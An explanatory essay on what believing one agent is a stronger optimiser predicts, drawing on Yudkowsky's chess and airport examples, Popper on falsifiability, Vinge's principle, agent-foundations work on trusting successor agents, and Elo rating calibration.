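# What it means to expect that one agent is a stronger optimiser than another

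## What is the puzzle about believing that an agent is stronger?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a chess player, a company or a chess program. One agent is a stronger optimiser than another when it is better at getting the outcomes it prefers. People often hold beliefs of this kind about agents far more skilled than themselves. A patient trusts one surgeon over another, and a beginner at chess is sure that the world champion would beat the best player in the local club. Neither the patient nor the beginner could do the work themselves, or even follow it closely, so it is hard to say what they are expecting. Someone who cannot tell a good move from a very good one seems to have nothing to watch for that would show the belief to be right or wrong.

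*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the puzzle with chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, compares Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, with an invented grandmaster, "Mr G", who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays far too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess Kasparov's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself. He would guess Mr G's move in the same position the same way, and so reach the same answer. His predictions for the two men are therefore identical in every position, yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player. He asks whether that belief is "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance".

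The worry rests on a test that Yudkowsky (2007) had proposed a year earlier in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. The test is to ask which experiences a belief predicts or, better, prohibits. In his example of a belief that fails, a student learns that a fictitious novelist is "retropositional", as shown by the "alienated resublimation" in the novelist's books. The student can repeat this on a quiz, but has no particular expectations about the next novel as a result. "Kasparov is better than Mr G" would fail in the same way if it implied only further claims about Kasparov's talent.

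### Probability on the result

Yudkowsky's answer is to look at how the game ends instead of at the moves. Every finished game ends in a position that is a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr G or a draw. (Yudkowsky treats resignation as a legal move that leads to a lost position.) Believing that Kasparov is better means putting more probability on the final positions that he has won, and the greater one thinks his advantage is, the more probability one puts on them.

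For example, an observer who thinks the two men are equal might give each a 30% chance of winning and leave 40% for a draw. Another, who thinks Kasparov is clearly better, might give him 60%, with 30% for a draw and 10% for Mr G. These observers could agree about every move of the game and still disagree about who is likely to win. Chess federations publish Elo ratings, which express this sort of disagreement as a difference in expected score.

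The three groups of final positions are outcome classes, which are sets of final states grouped by what matters to the agent. A checkmate on move 23 and a resignation in a rook ending six hours later leave very different positions on the board, but they belong to the same class if Kasparov wins both times. The classes come from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better for a given agent. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), the sequel to the Kasparov post, Yudkowsky gives an example with five outcomes, A < B ~ C < D ~ E. An agent with this ordering likes A least and prefers D or E to the rest. It doesn't care whether it gets B or C, or whether it gets D or E. In chess, an observer who knows which colour Kasparov has can get the ordering from the rules. An observer who doesn't know his colour cannot say whether White or Black will win, which, as Yudkowsky points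 out, is different from confidently predicting a draw.

Such differences can be measured in bits. A bit is a unit of improbability or of evidence, and each bit is a factor of two. A fair coin landing heads is one bit improbable. Correctly guessing which of the 64 squares of a chessboard a friend has in mind is six bits improbable, since 64 is 2 to the sixth power, and twenty bits is about one chance in a million. In the example above, a win for Kasparov is twice as probable on the second observer's view as on the first's (60% against 30%), so each such win is one bit of evidence for the second view. A win for Mr G is three times as probable on the first view, so it is about 1.6 bits of evidence for that view. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, also proposed measuring how powerful an agent is in bits, which is more contentious.

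### How a vague prediction can fail

The prediction "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of positions, so a sceptic might say it is hardly a prediction. Yudkowsky grants that the classes of positions are "extremely vague", but he replies that an equally enormous number of positions would falsify it.

This way of judging a claim goes back to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), he defined the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers, meaning the possible observation reports that contradict it. The more a statement forbids, the more it tells us about the world. Popper compares the claim that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles with the claim that all planets move in ellipses. A comet on a long elliptical path would refute the first claim but not the second.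 Any observation that refuted the second would also refute the first, because planets are heavenly bodies and a circle is a special case of an ellipse. So the claim about circles has greater content, even though it is false.

Claims at the other end of the scale rule out no outcome. Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. Adler's theory explains both equally easily, by saying that each man needed to prove to himself that he dared to do what he did. Einstein's theory of gravitation was much riskier, because it implied that stars close to the sun would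 appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and the photographs could have shown no displacement.

Popper also complains that soothsayers predict things so vaguely that they can hardly be wrong. Nobody can settle afterwards whether such a prophecy came true. The prediction "Kasparov wins" is vague only in that it covers a great many positions, and any arbiter can tell whether a finished game ended in one of them. An admirer of Kasparov could still make the prediction untestable by treating each win as proof of his genius and each loss as proof that he was trying out something deep, but it would then no longer rule out any result.

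Yudkowsky overstates what a lost position can "definitely" falsify. It can falsify the flat prediction that Kasparov will win this game, but the belief that he is the better player is a matter of degree, and somebody who gave him a 60% chance has not been contradicted when he loses. Popper met the same difficulty with coins. No finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair, since any run has some chance of happening. A physicist would still drop the claim if the coin kept landing on the same side. Popper says that such a claim has been "practically falsified", meaning that people decide, as a rule of method, to treat sufficiently improbable results as if the hypothesis forbade them. For beliefs about strength, it is sensible to include in empirical content the observations that a belief makes less likely, as well as those it rules out. A single win for Mr G then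 counts a little against Kasparov's superiority, and a long string of wins counts heavily.

Chess at least avoids another problem Popper raised, because few people dispute who won a game. In laboratory work, an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for this reason, he held that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice to overturn a theory.

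### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's second example is meant to show that we often predict where a process will end without being able to predict its steps, and not only in chess. He is visiting a distant city, and a friend who lives there offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the neighbourhood, so he cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at any junction. But he is confident, even before he gets in, that it will arrive at the airport. He would make the same prediction if his friend lived on the other side of the city, though every turn might then be different.

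Most prediction works differently from the passenger's. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be next year by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step. Some simple cases allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But that shortcut works equally well for minute 37. The passenger's method predicts the end of the journey but not the middle, and it does not require knowing the starting point.

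What the method does need is some knowledge of the driver. The passenger must believe three things:

- The friend wants him to catch the flight. A friend who secretly hoped that he would stay another week might drive just as skilfully to somewhere else.
- The friend can plan well enough to get a car across a city on time.
- The friend knows this city. Yudkowsky describes this as a relation between the driver and the place, and the passenger can believe that it holds without knowing one street name himself.

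Each of these can be false, and a passenger may have good evidence for each. In the chess case, the observer similarly assumes that Kasparov is trying to win, which would be a mistake if he were letting a child beat him at a charity event, and relies on Kasparov's record for the rest.

Yudkowsky thinks "intelligence" is too narrow a word for what such cases have in common. He prefers "optimisation process", by which he means anything that reliably moves the world towards outcomes ranked high in some ordering, whether or not it thinks. His standard example of an unthinking one is natural selection. A biologist cannot foresee the exact form of the next organism, but can expect its parts to serve survival and reproduction. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky adds that, in practice, the label is useful when a process is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state and exact actions.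 It is not useful for a billiard table, because normally the only way to know where the balls will come to rest is to work through the collisions.

Readers of Yudkowsky's original post questioned which systems should count as optimisers. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably off the bumpers but still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether this made gravity a genius. The best short reply was that gravity does not let water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A driver going to the airport, by contrast, will head away from it to reach the motorway, and a chess player will give up a queen to force mate. Another reader thought the puzzle was less remarkable than Yudkowsky made it sound. With a thermostat set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many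 people are in the room. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because a thermostat is a very weak optimiser with very few possible actions, and the prediction has the same form.

### Vinge's Law

The puzzle assumed that a weak player cannot foresee a champion's moves. The argument that this must be so started in science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, gives the moral in Yudkowsky's wording: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." An author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think.

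The version for real agents is called Vinge's Principle, and the usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*). If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well as it does by making the move you predicted at each turn. But you do not play as well as Deep Blue, so you cannot predict all its moves. The same is true of the engineers who built it, who had to give up the ability to foresee its play to make it better than themselves.

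The conclusion does not apply to every move or every game. A beginner can still foresee some of a stronger player's moves, such as an obvious recapture or the only legal way out of check. It also doesn't apply to games that anyone can play perfectly. A careful child already knows a best reply to every move in noughts and crosses, so a smarter player can't do better. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to prediction "without machine aid". A reader of that entry objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's whole program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. That is true, but the person would then also be playing as well as Deep Blue, only far more slowly, as the argument implies. The principle still holds for anyone who has to predict the moves in the time a game allows.

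The Deep Blue argument shows only that a weaker player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves, since anyone who could predict them could also play them. A weak player can still know that Deep Blue will win, because knowing this does not help in choosing where to put a knight. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position. They could not say what it would play, but they knew that its moves would be aimed at winning and had good reason to think that the moves would be effective. The argument therefore does not support Vinge's bleak and more sweeping conclusion that once there are minds greater than ours, the world will "pass beyond our understanding".

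Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their result as the agent gets stronger. The article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds superior to our own. The observer's confidence in the result cannot come from the moves being unpredictable, because a program that chose its moves at random could be just as hard to predict, and no one would expect it to beat Kasparov.

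## How can an outcome be predictable when the moves are not?

The moves of a chess game determine who wins, so it can seem odd for an observer to be confident that Deep Blue will win while having little idea of which moves it will play.

Arbital gives a thought experiment in which you play against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. Even a poor player can make these probabilities well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance are played about one time in ten. One way is to spread the probability evenly. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you give each 5%, and it will play exactly one of them. You can probably improve on this a little by giving less probability to moves that obviously lose a piece for nothing. Now imagine a second machine, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would have written down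 for Deep Blue in the same position.

On every turn, your forecast for RandomBlue's move is the same as your forecast for Deep Blue's. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, and you have a good chance against RandomBlue.

Yudkowsky had described the same machine in a 2008 essay on what he called creative surprises, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. He imagined sitting in a box, receiving chess positions and assigning probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves. A computer then picked each move at random according to those probabilities. He expected this machine to play far worse than he does, even though it relied on his own chess knowledge. Yudkowsky plays the best move he can see, but the machine plays that move only some of the time, because he is never very sure that Kasparov would choose it.

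Small chances of a blunder also add up. If you forecast a 5% chance that RandomBlue makes a losing blunder on each turn, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

Yudkowsky wrote that RandomBlue would sometimes play dreadful moves that the real Kasparov "would never make", such as opening by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares. One reader of the essay objected that if Yudkowsky was sure of this, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and then RandomBlue would never play it either. The reader is right about that opening move. But a weak player cannot rule out every blunder this way, because some moves that look like blunders to him are brilliant sacrifices, so he has to leave a little probability on all of them. RandomBlue therefore plays such moves regardless of whether they work, while Kasparov plays them when he sees that they do.

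Another reader suggested that RandomBlue is weak because it draws one move at a time, so it starts one plan and then switches to another. That probably explains some of its weakness. Somebody replied that most chess programs carry no plan over from move to move and still play superbly, but a program that analyses each position afresh will often find the same plan again, while a random draw may not. RandomBlue would still be weak if the whole game depended on a single move, and that case is simple enough to work out in full.

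### A sacrifice that may not work

Suppose a player has two moves. Move B gives up the queen for an attack, and it always wins if the sacrifice is sound and always loses if it isn't. Move A is solid and wins 60% of the time, whether or not B is sound. The observer cannot work out whether B is sound, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is.

A strong player can work out whether B is sound, and plays it exactly when it is. A random player plays B 10% of the time regardless. The observer therefore gives B a probability of 10% for both players. The table shows the probability he should give each combination of the move played and whether B is sound.

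| Combination | Strong player | Random player | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays B, which is sound | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Plays B, which is unsound | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Plays A, though B is sound | 0% | 9% | 60% |
| Plays A, and B is unsound | 90% | 81% | 60% |

To forecast the result, the observer multiplies the probability of each move by its chance of winning and adds the products. For the strong player this gives 10% + (90% × 0.6) = 64%. For the random player it gives 1% + (90% × 0.6) = 55%. The observer would always play A and win 60% of the time. The random player therefore does worse than the observer, whose beliefs it copies, as Yudkowsky expected.

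In both columns, B has a 10% chance of being played and a 10% chance of being sound. The columns differ in how often the two occur together, which statisticians call the joint distribution of the move and the fact. An observer who believes that a player is strong expects the player's moves to correlate with facts that the observer cannot compute. Even a carefully made list of move probabilities leaves out this correlation.

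Now suppose B appears on the board. If the strong player made the move, the observer's forecast of a win rises from 64% to 100%. If the random player made it, the forecast falls from 55% to 10%, even though the move is the same and equally surprising in both cases.

The observer can also learn from the dull move. When the strong player chooses A, the observer can conclude that the sacrifice would have failed. When the random player chooses A, the observer still thinks the sacrifice had a 10% chance of working. Arbital lists this kind of inference, from the action an agent chose to the actions it passed over, among the features of reasoning about stronger agents.

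Suppose the observer doesn't know which of the two players he is watching and thinks each equally likely. Seeing B doesn't help him tell them apart, because both players choose it 10% of the time. He therefore forecasts a 55% chance of a win, halfway between the strong player's 100% and the weak player's 10%. A win is ten times as probable if the strong player chose B, so it is about 3.3 bits of evidence for the strong player, and a loss rules the strong player out.

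Real players make mistakes, so suppose the strong player is good but not perfect. He plays B in 80% of the cases in which it is sound and in 2% of the cases in which it isn't. After seeing B, the observer should think it 82% likely to be sound, which is still better than the 60% chance with A. But the margin for error is small, because unsound sacrifices are nine times as common as sound ones here. If the player chose B in more than about 6% of the unsound cases, he would do worse after B than after A. A surprising move from such a player should lower the observer's estimate of his chances, even if he spots most of the sacrifices that work. A club player who likes flashy attacks may well be in this position.

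### What a surprising move tells you

Arbital explains the reaction to a surprising move in terms of how Deep Blue chooses moves in a real game. Deep Blue estimates how good each legal move is for its chances of winning, and plays the one with the highest estimate. Suppose you expected a certain rook move, and it plays a strange-looking knight move instead. Deep Blue must have rated the knight move above the rook move, perhaps because the rook move was worse than you thought. But it also rated the knight move above every other legal move, including several that you considered much better, and you probably didn't overrate all of those. More likely, the knight move is much better than it looked, so you now expect the rest of the game to go worse for you than you did before.

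This inference assumes that Deep Blue is efficient relative to you, meaning that you cannot predictably find a better move than the one it plays. You have no reason to assume this of RandomBlue. When it makes a strange move, the randomly chosen move is probably as bad as you think, and you can expect to win sooner.

A reader of the 2008 essay pointed out that surprises also make you more confident of the result when your opponent picks legal moves at random, because the odder its moves are, the surer you are that you will win. With a strong player, you grow more confident of a result that the player wants.

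### Logical omniscience

The observer of the sacrifice can see the whole board and knows all the rules. That information determines whether B is sound, so he is uncertain only because there is too much to work out.

Standard probability theory has no place for this kind of uncertainty. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why with the example of a closed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. You may be unsure which chute the ball will come out of because you don't know which machine is in the box. Probability theory deals with that easily, but it assumes that if you knew which machine it was, you would also know where the ball would come out. It assumes you are logically omniscient, meaning that you know everything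 that follows from what you know. A real person could have the complete blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Soares and Fallenstein call such a person logically uncertain. A chess player is also logically uncertain, because she knows the rules and can see the whole board but can't work out everything that follows from them.

For a logically omniscient observer, the gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue would disappear. In the example, he would know whether B was sound. If it was, he would be certain that the strong player would play it, so a lottery run on his forecasts would play it too, and both would win every time. If it wasn't, both would play A and win 60% of the time.

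The same holds for whole games. The probability of a complete game is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second move given the first, and so on to the end. RandomBlue draws its moves from the very probabilities that the observer assigns to Deep Blue. So against the same opponent, every complete game must be exactly as probable with RandomBlue as it is with Deep Blue. The rules say who won each of those games. Add up the ones that the machine wins, and the total must be the same for both. (The observer's probabilities have to take account of the moves so far as well as the position on the board, since earlier moves may be evidence about what sort of opponent he is facing.)

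A human observer never does this sum, because there are far too many possible games. He forecasts the result from other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record. The sum would give RandomBlue's poor results and contradict his confidence in Deep Blue, so his beliefs about Deep Blue are, strictly speaking, inconsistent. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a parenthesis, noting that the situation can arise only because he does not hold an explicit probability distribution over entire games.

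The observer should not restore consistency by giving up his forecast of the result, because his move forecasts were the rougher guesses. A philosopher might still object that inconsistent probabilities are irrational. The usual argument is that a bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that each look fair to you but together are certain to lose you money. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that this argument tacitly assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as you do, since anyone can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more. But it is less clear what counts as knowing the same amount when people differ in how much they can calculate. A bookmaker who could work through every possible game of chess would beat any human being, and this would show only that he could calculate more. Demski and colleagues start instead from logical induction, a theory in which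 a reasoner must avoid being easy to exploit in this way, where "easy" depends partly on how much computation the exploitation takes.

The gap also narrows gradually as the observer improves. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a machine that draws its moves from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves. It would easily beat most people, though Kasparov could probably beat it by avoiding the mistakes it occasionally makes. If Kasparov could play chess perfectly, the machine could too.

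### Knowing an agent only by its goals

Suppose Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows, and perhaps more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to achieve them at least as well as the best plan he could think of would. He can't predict what she will do, and he can narrow down his expectations only by finding out what is good or bad for her goals. Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agency, calls this "Vingean agency", after Vinge.

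This way of thinking about an agent is unusual because it makes almost no use of the agent's beliefs. We normally explain what people do by what they want and what they believe. Bob does not think that Alice is wrong about anything, so his best guess about what she believes is always what he believes himself. If she is looking for cheese and turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably on the left, not just that she thinks it is. The observer who saw the strong player give up his queen made the same inference about the sacrifice.

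Vingean agency disappears if Bob comes to know more than Alice. As he learns more, or calculates further, he begins to predict her moves. In the extreme case he can predict every step, and knowing her goals doesn't help him further. Demski gives the example of ants in his house. He understands how they find food, so he could predict them from their habits, although it is usually easier just to assume that they will find it. In intermediate cases, each agent knows things that the other doesn't, so Bob has to keep track of what Alice believes as well as what she wants.

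Demski worries that decision theorists mostly study agents from the omniscient end of this range. In well-known theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, they start with an agent's choices in every possible situation, including ones it will never face, and look for probabilities and preferences that fit those choices. Someone who already knows all these choices doesn't need goals to predict what the agent will do.

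A reader asked why the disappearance should be a problem. Someone who has never seen a helium balloon can use the densities of the gases and Archimedes' principle to predict that it will rise. With enough computing power, they could make the same prediction by following every molecule, but nobody thinks that this discredits the idea of density. Every abstraction is unnecessary to an observer who can perfectly compute the level below it. Demski replied that he was trying to explain a gap in expected utility theory, which is in many ways the best-developed account of agency but makes no empirical predictions and has no clear connection with optimisation. He compared this to studying entropy while leaving out uncertainty.

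The balloon seems to deserve more weight than Demski gives it, at least on whether strength is real. An observer who could compute all of Deep Blue's moves would no longer need to reason from its goal, but he could still see that it wins, and Deep Blue would be no weaker. Demski is right that the method of prediction depends on the observer. A modern chess program could treat Deep Blue much as Demski treats the ants.

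The condition that Alice knows everything Bob knows is also very demanding. Another reader remarked that even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would have trouble inferring some things we know if it had received no information about the outside world. Even a well-informed driver can be unaware of something his passenger knows. If the passenger has just read on his phone that the motorway is closed, he should expect his friend, who hasn't heard, to drive towards it anyway. To predict the route, he then needs to think about what his friend believes.

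Demski was unsure about one of his own examples. Alice is a physicist who covers a whiteboard with mathematics so strange that Bob can't even divide it into equations. Bob can't ask himself what he would write in her place, and his own view of what would be best to write doesn't help him predict what she will write next. He can only predict from habits he has observed, such as her fondness for the letter beta.

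### Trusting a successor without knowing what it will do

People rely on reasoning they cannot foresee, even their own. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She can't know in advance what she will think of, but she wouldn't take the minute if she expected to spend it looking for ways to lose.

Some researchers have tried to express this kind of trust in formal logic, for programs that build other programs or rewrite themselves. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent that has full control over the design of a much more intelligent successor and wants it to serve the first agent's goals reliably. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the Deep Blue argument applies here too, so the first agent can't list what the successor would do in every situation and check that each action is good.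 They contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against a list of rules, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war and will invent strategies nobody listed.

Vinge's Principle therefore becomes a rule about what the first agent's reasoning may contain. As Arbital states it, the successor's actions, along with what it senses and thinks, should appear only inside quantifiers. A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is". The rule forbids an argument that goes through the actions one at a time ("in this position it will move the knight, which is good; in that position it will castle, which is also good"). It allows a general claim:

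For every situation *s* and every action *a*, if the successor does *a* in *s*, then *a* serves the goal.

The first agent can believe this without knowing any of the successor's actions in advance. A chess player likewise believes that whatever move Deep Blue makes in this position will be good. This also explains why you react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. When Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, you can substitute the sacrifice for *a* and conclude that it is good. You have no such general belief about RandomBlue's moves, so if it sacrifices its queen, you can conclude only that the move was randomly selected.

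The general claim is difficult to prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a tile repeating across a floor. If each agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves the goal, the first agent has to be sure that whatever its successor proves is true before approving it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this requires much more than approving one action, because the first agent has to accept every judgement that the second might ever make.

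A consistent formal system that is powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the first agent relies on such a system, it therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, so it cannot prove that a successor is sound by showing that the successor reasons in the same way. This problem is known as the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It doesn't affect a spectator at a chess match, who needs only good evidence, rather than a proof, that Deep Blue plays well.

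Agents that reason with probabilities might avoid the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the same difficulties carried over into early systems of probabilistic logic. Demski and colleagues were more hopeful, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They proved that, under certain assumptions, one kind of agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. This agent knows that it will make its later decisions by choosing the action with the highest expected value, but not which action that will be. Vinge's Principle requires this sort of abstract trust, although the proof covers only modifications that change a single decision.

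They also point out a weakness in it. The proof assumes that the agent expects at least as good an outcome from its later choice as it would if it already knew the best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation" of the principle. The observer in the sacrifice example could expect the strong player to win 64% of the time only because the player was certain never to misjudge a sacrifice. A real agent has to estimate how good its later reasoning will be, and can get this wrong. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for such errors and gives conditions under which their average shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

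## What does the belief predict about results, and what would refute it?

An observer who trusts Deep Blue because of its record needs a way to turn that record into a forecast. Chess players have used Elo ratings for this since 1960, when the United States Chess Federation adopted Arpad Elo's system. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. "Kasparov is stronger than Mr G" can then become "Kasparov is 200 points stronger than Mr G", which predicts a specific score over a long match.

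### From ratings to scores

If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula for his expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of 50%. A lead of 70 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 60%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. The odds in the stronger player's favour, E/(1 − E), are 10^(d/400), so every additional 400 points multiplies them by ten.

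A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The formula does not distinguish between a player expected to win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24 and one expected to win 52 and draw 48, because both have an expected score of 76%. The observer who gave Kasparov a 60% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a draw expected him to score 75%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 190 points.

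After each game, the system compares the player's actual score, S, with the expected one and moves the rating accordingly:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

K controls how fast ratings change. The International Chess Federation's current rules (FIDE, 2023) set it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. Suppose a player rated 1600, with a K of 20, beats one rated 1800. His expected score was 0.24 and he scored 1, so he gains about 15 points. He would have gained about 5 for a draw and lost about 5 for a defeat.

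The formula assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results, and that only the difference between two players' numbers matters. A player rated 1200 should do as well against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2700 does against one rated 2500. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. In its strict form, it also assumes that no player's strength changes.

### A bet against a master

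In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by Yudkowsky, a small-town club player called Mr Humman is about to face a visiting International Master. When a woman named Tessa asks how he rates his chances, he says "forty-sixty" in the master's favour, and seems to think this is modest. Tessa looks up the title and tells him that International Masters are rated 2400 or more, so he is claiming to be about 2330. Her arithmetic is right, because odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 70 points if we ignore draws.

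Humman had already given a number for his chances, and the formula only converts that number into a rating. This holds even if he is right to protest that a single number can't summarise his style of play.

Tessa then offers him three-to-one odds. If he stakes $100, he will win $300 or lose his stake, so with a 40% chance of winning he would make $60 on average. She adds that by the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run, he should bet 20% of everything he owns. Humman declines, asking why he would bet when he will probably lose. But at three to one, he needs to win only one game in four to break even. If he would turn down even a small bet on these terms because he expects to lose money, he must think his chance is below 25%, and so that his rating is below about 2210. He may instead be declining because he dislikes gambling, as he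 tells Tessa that he is a chess player, not a gambler.

Humman loses the game and is reasonably untroubled, because he had given a loss a 60% chance. Even compared with a prediction that he was certain to lose, the result is only 0.74 bits of evidence against his own. If both predictions stayed the same for every game, nine losses in a row would favour the certain one by about 100 to 1.

### How many games does it take?

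The same calculation works for any two claims about strength. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Anna is 400 points stronger than Ben or equal to him. We can leave out draws, since the formula gives no probability for them, and assume that the games are independent.

If Anna is 400 points stronger, she wins with probability 0.91; if they are equal, with probability 0.5. A win for her is therefore 1.82 times as probable on the first claim as on the second, and it adds log₂ 1.82 = 0.86 bits of evidence for the first. A loss has a probability of 0.09 on the first claim and 0.5 on the second, so it removes 2.46 bits. If Anna really is 400 points stronger, the average gain per game is

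0.91 × 0.86 − 0.09 × 2.46 = 0.56 bits.

If Anna is 400 points stronger, an observer who starts out undecided will need about 12 games on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of that claim, which takes 6.64 bits of evidence. If the players are equal, each game adds an average of 0.80 bits of evidence against the claim, and eight or nine games should be enough to bring the odds to 100 to 1 against it.

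Smaller differences take much longer to establish. The table compares three possible leads with equality.

| Claimed lead | Expected score | A win adds | A loss removes | Average gain if true | Games for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 60% | 0.26 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.03 bits | about 230 |
| 200 points | 76% | 0.60 bits | 1.06 bits | 0.20 bits | about 33 |
| 400 points | 91% | 0.86 bits | 2.46 bits | 0.56 bits | about 12 |

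Detecting a lead of 10 rating points takes about 11,000 games. Members of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has rated chess programs since 1984, once thought that 40 games between two programs was a lot. By about 1995, experience had led them to warn readers that 40 games could almost never settle which program was better, and that differences of 10 or 20 points on their list meant nothing. They added that two equal programs might well score 28–12 in one match and 12–28 in the next. This exaggerates a little, because even without draws, equal players produce a margin that wide in only about one 40-game match in 60, and draws make it rarer still.

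The claim that Kasparov is stronger than Mr G is hard to refute if it doesn't include a margin. If Mr G beats him 12 times in a row, we can rule out a lead of 400 rating points. But if the two score about evenly over 100 games, Kasparov could still be 10 points better.

### What one upset shows

Suppose Anna has won often enough to make the odds 100 to 1 that she is 400 points stronger, and then loses a game. The odds fall to about 18 to 1. The loss cancels nearly three wins, but the observer should still think she is much stronger. If she is 400 points stronger, she should lose about one game in eleven, and she has a 61% chance of losing at least one of ten games.

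Humman usually beats Mr Chimzee, but he lost to him last week after a bad night's sleep, and he says this falsifies the whole theory of Elo ratings. Tessa replies that Humman wins 75% of the time, counting all the skills on both sides and how well each man has slept. That forecast allows for occasional losses, but each loss is still some evidence against it. A loss is twice as probable if the two men are equal, so last week's game is exactly one bit of evidence in favour of equality.

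Too few upsets can also be evidence against a 75% forecast. If Humman beat Chimzee 16 times in a row, which would have a 1% chance under Tessa's forecast, she should suspect that the gap was wider than she thought.

### Do favourites score as well as they should?

The rating system corrects itself after every surprise, so a test of it has to use the ratings as they stood before each game and check whether the forecasts came true. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for many years, has done this with very large numbers of games.

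*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) used 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010, nearly all those that FIDE rated in that period. The results followed a curve of the right shape, but favourites did slightly worse than predicted. Players rated 240 points above their opponents scored about 76% instead of 80%. When Sonas multiplied every rating difference by five sixths, the forecasts fitted the results closely. One reader blamed a FIDE rule that treated any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. Under this rule, a player who kept beating much weaker opponents would gain points he hadn't earned and become overrated.

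The stretching later got much worse. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) found that favourites with a 200-point lead were scoring only 68%. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against players rated near 1400, but were scoring 19%. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in performance were only about 60% as large as the published rating differences. Sonas thinks the main cause was the formula for a newcomer's first rating. It gave many improving young players ratings that were too low, so they took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. In March 2024 FIDE raised all ratings below 2000, by up to 400 points for the lowest-rated players.

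Players with a lead of 200 points scored 68%, which supports the belief that they were stronger. But it refutes the belief that they were as much stronger as their ratings implied, because the formula gives that score for a lead of about 130 points. Anyone who had bet on them at the odds implied by their ratings would have lost money.

### Players who have never met

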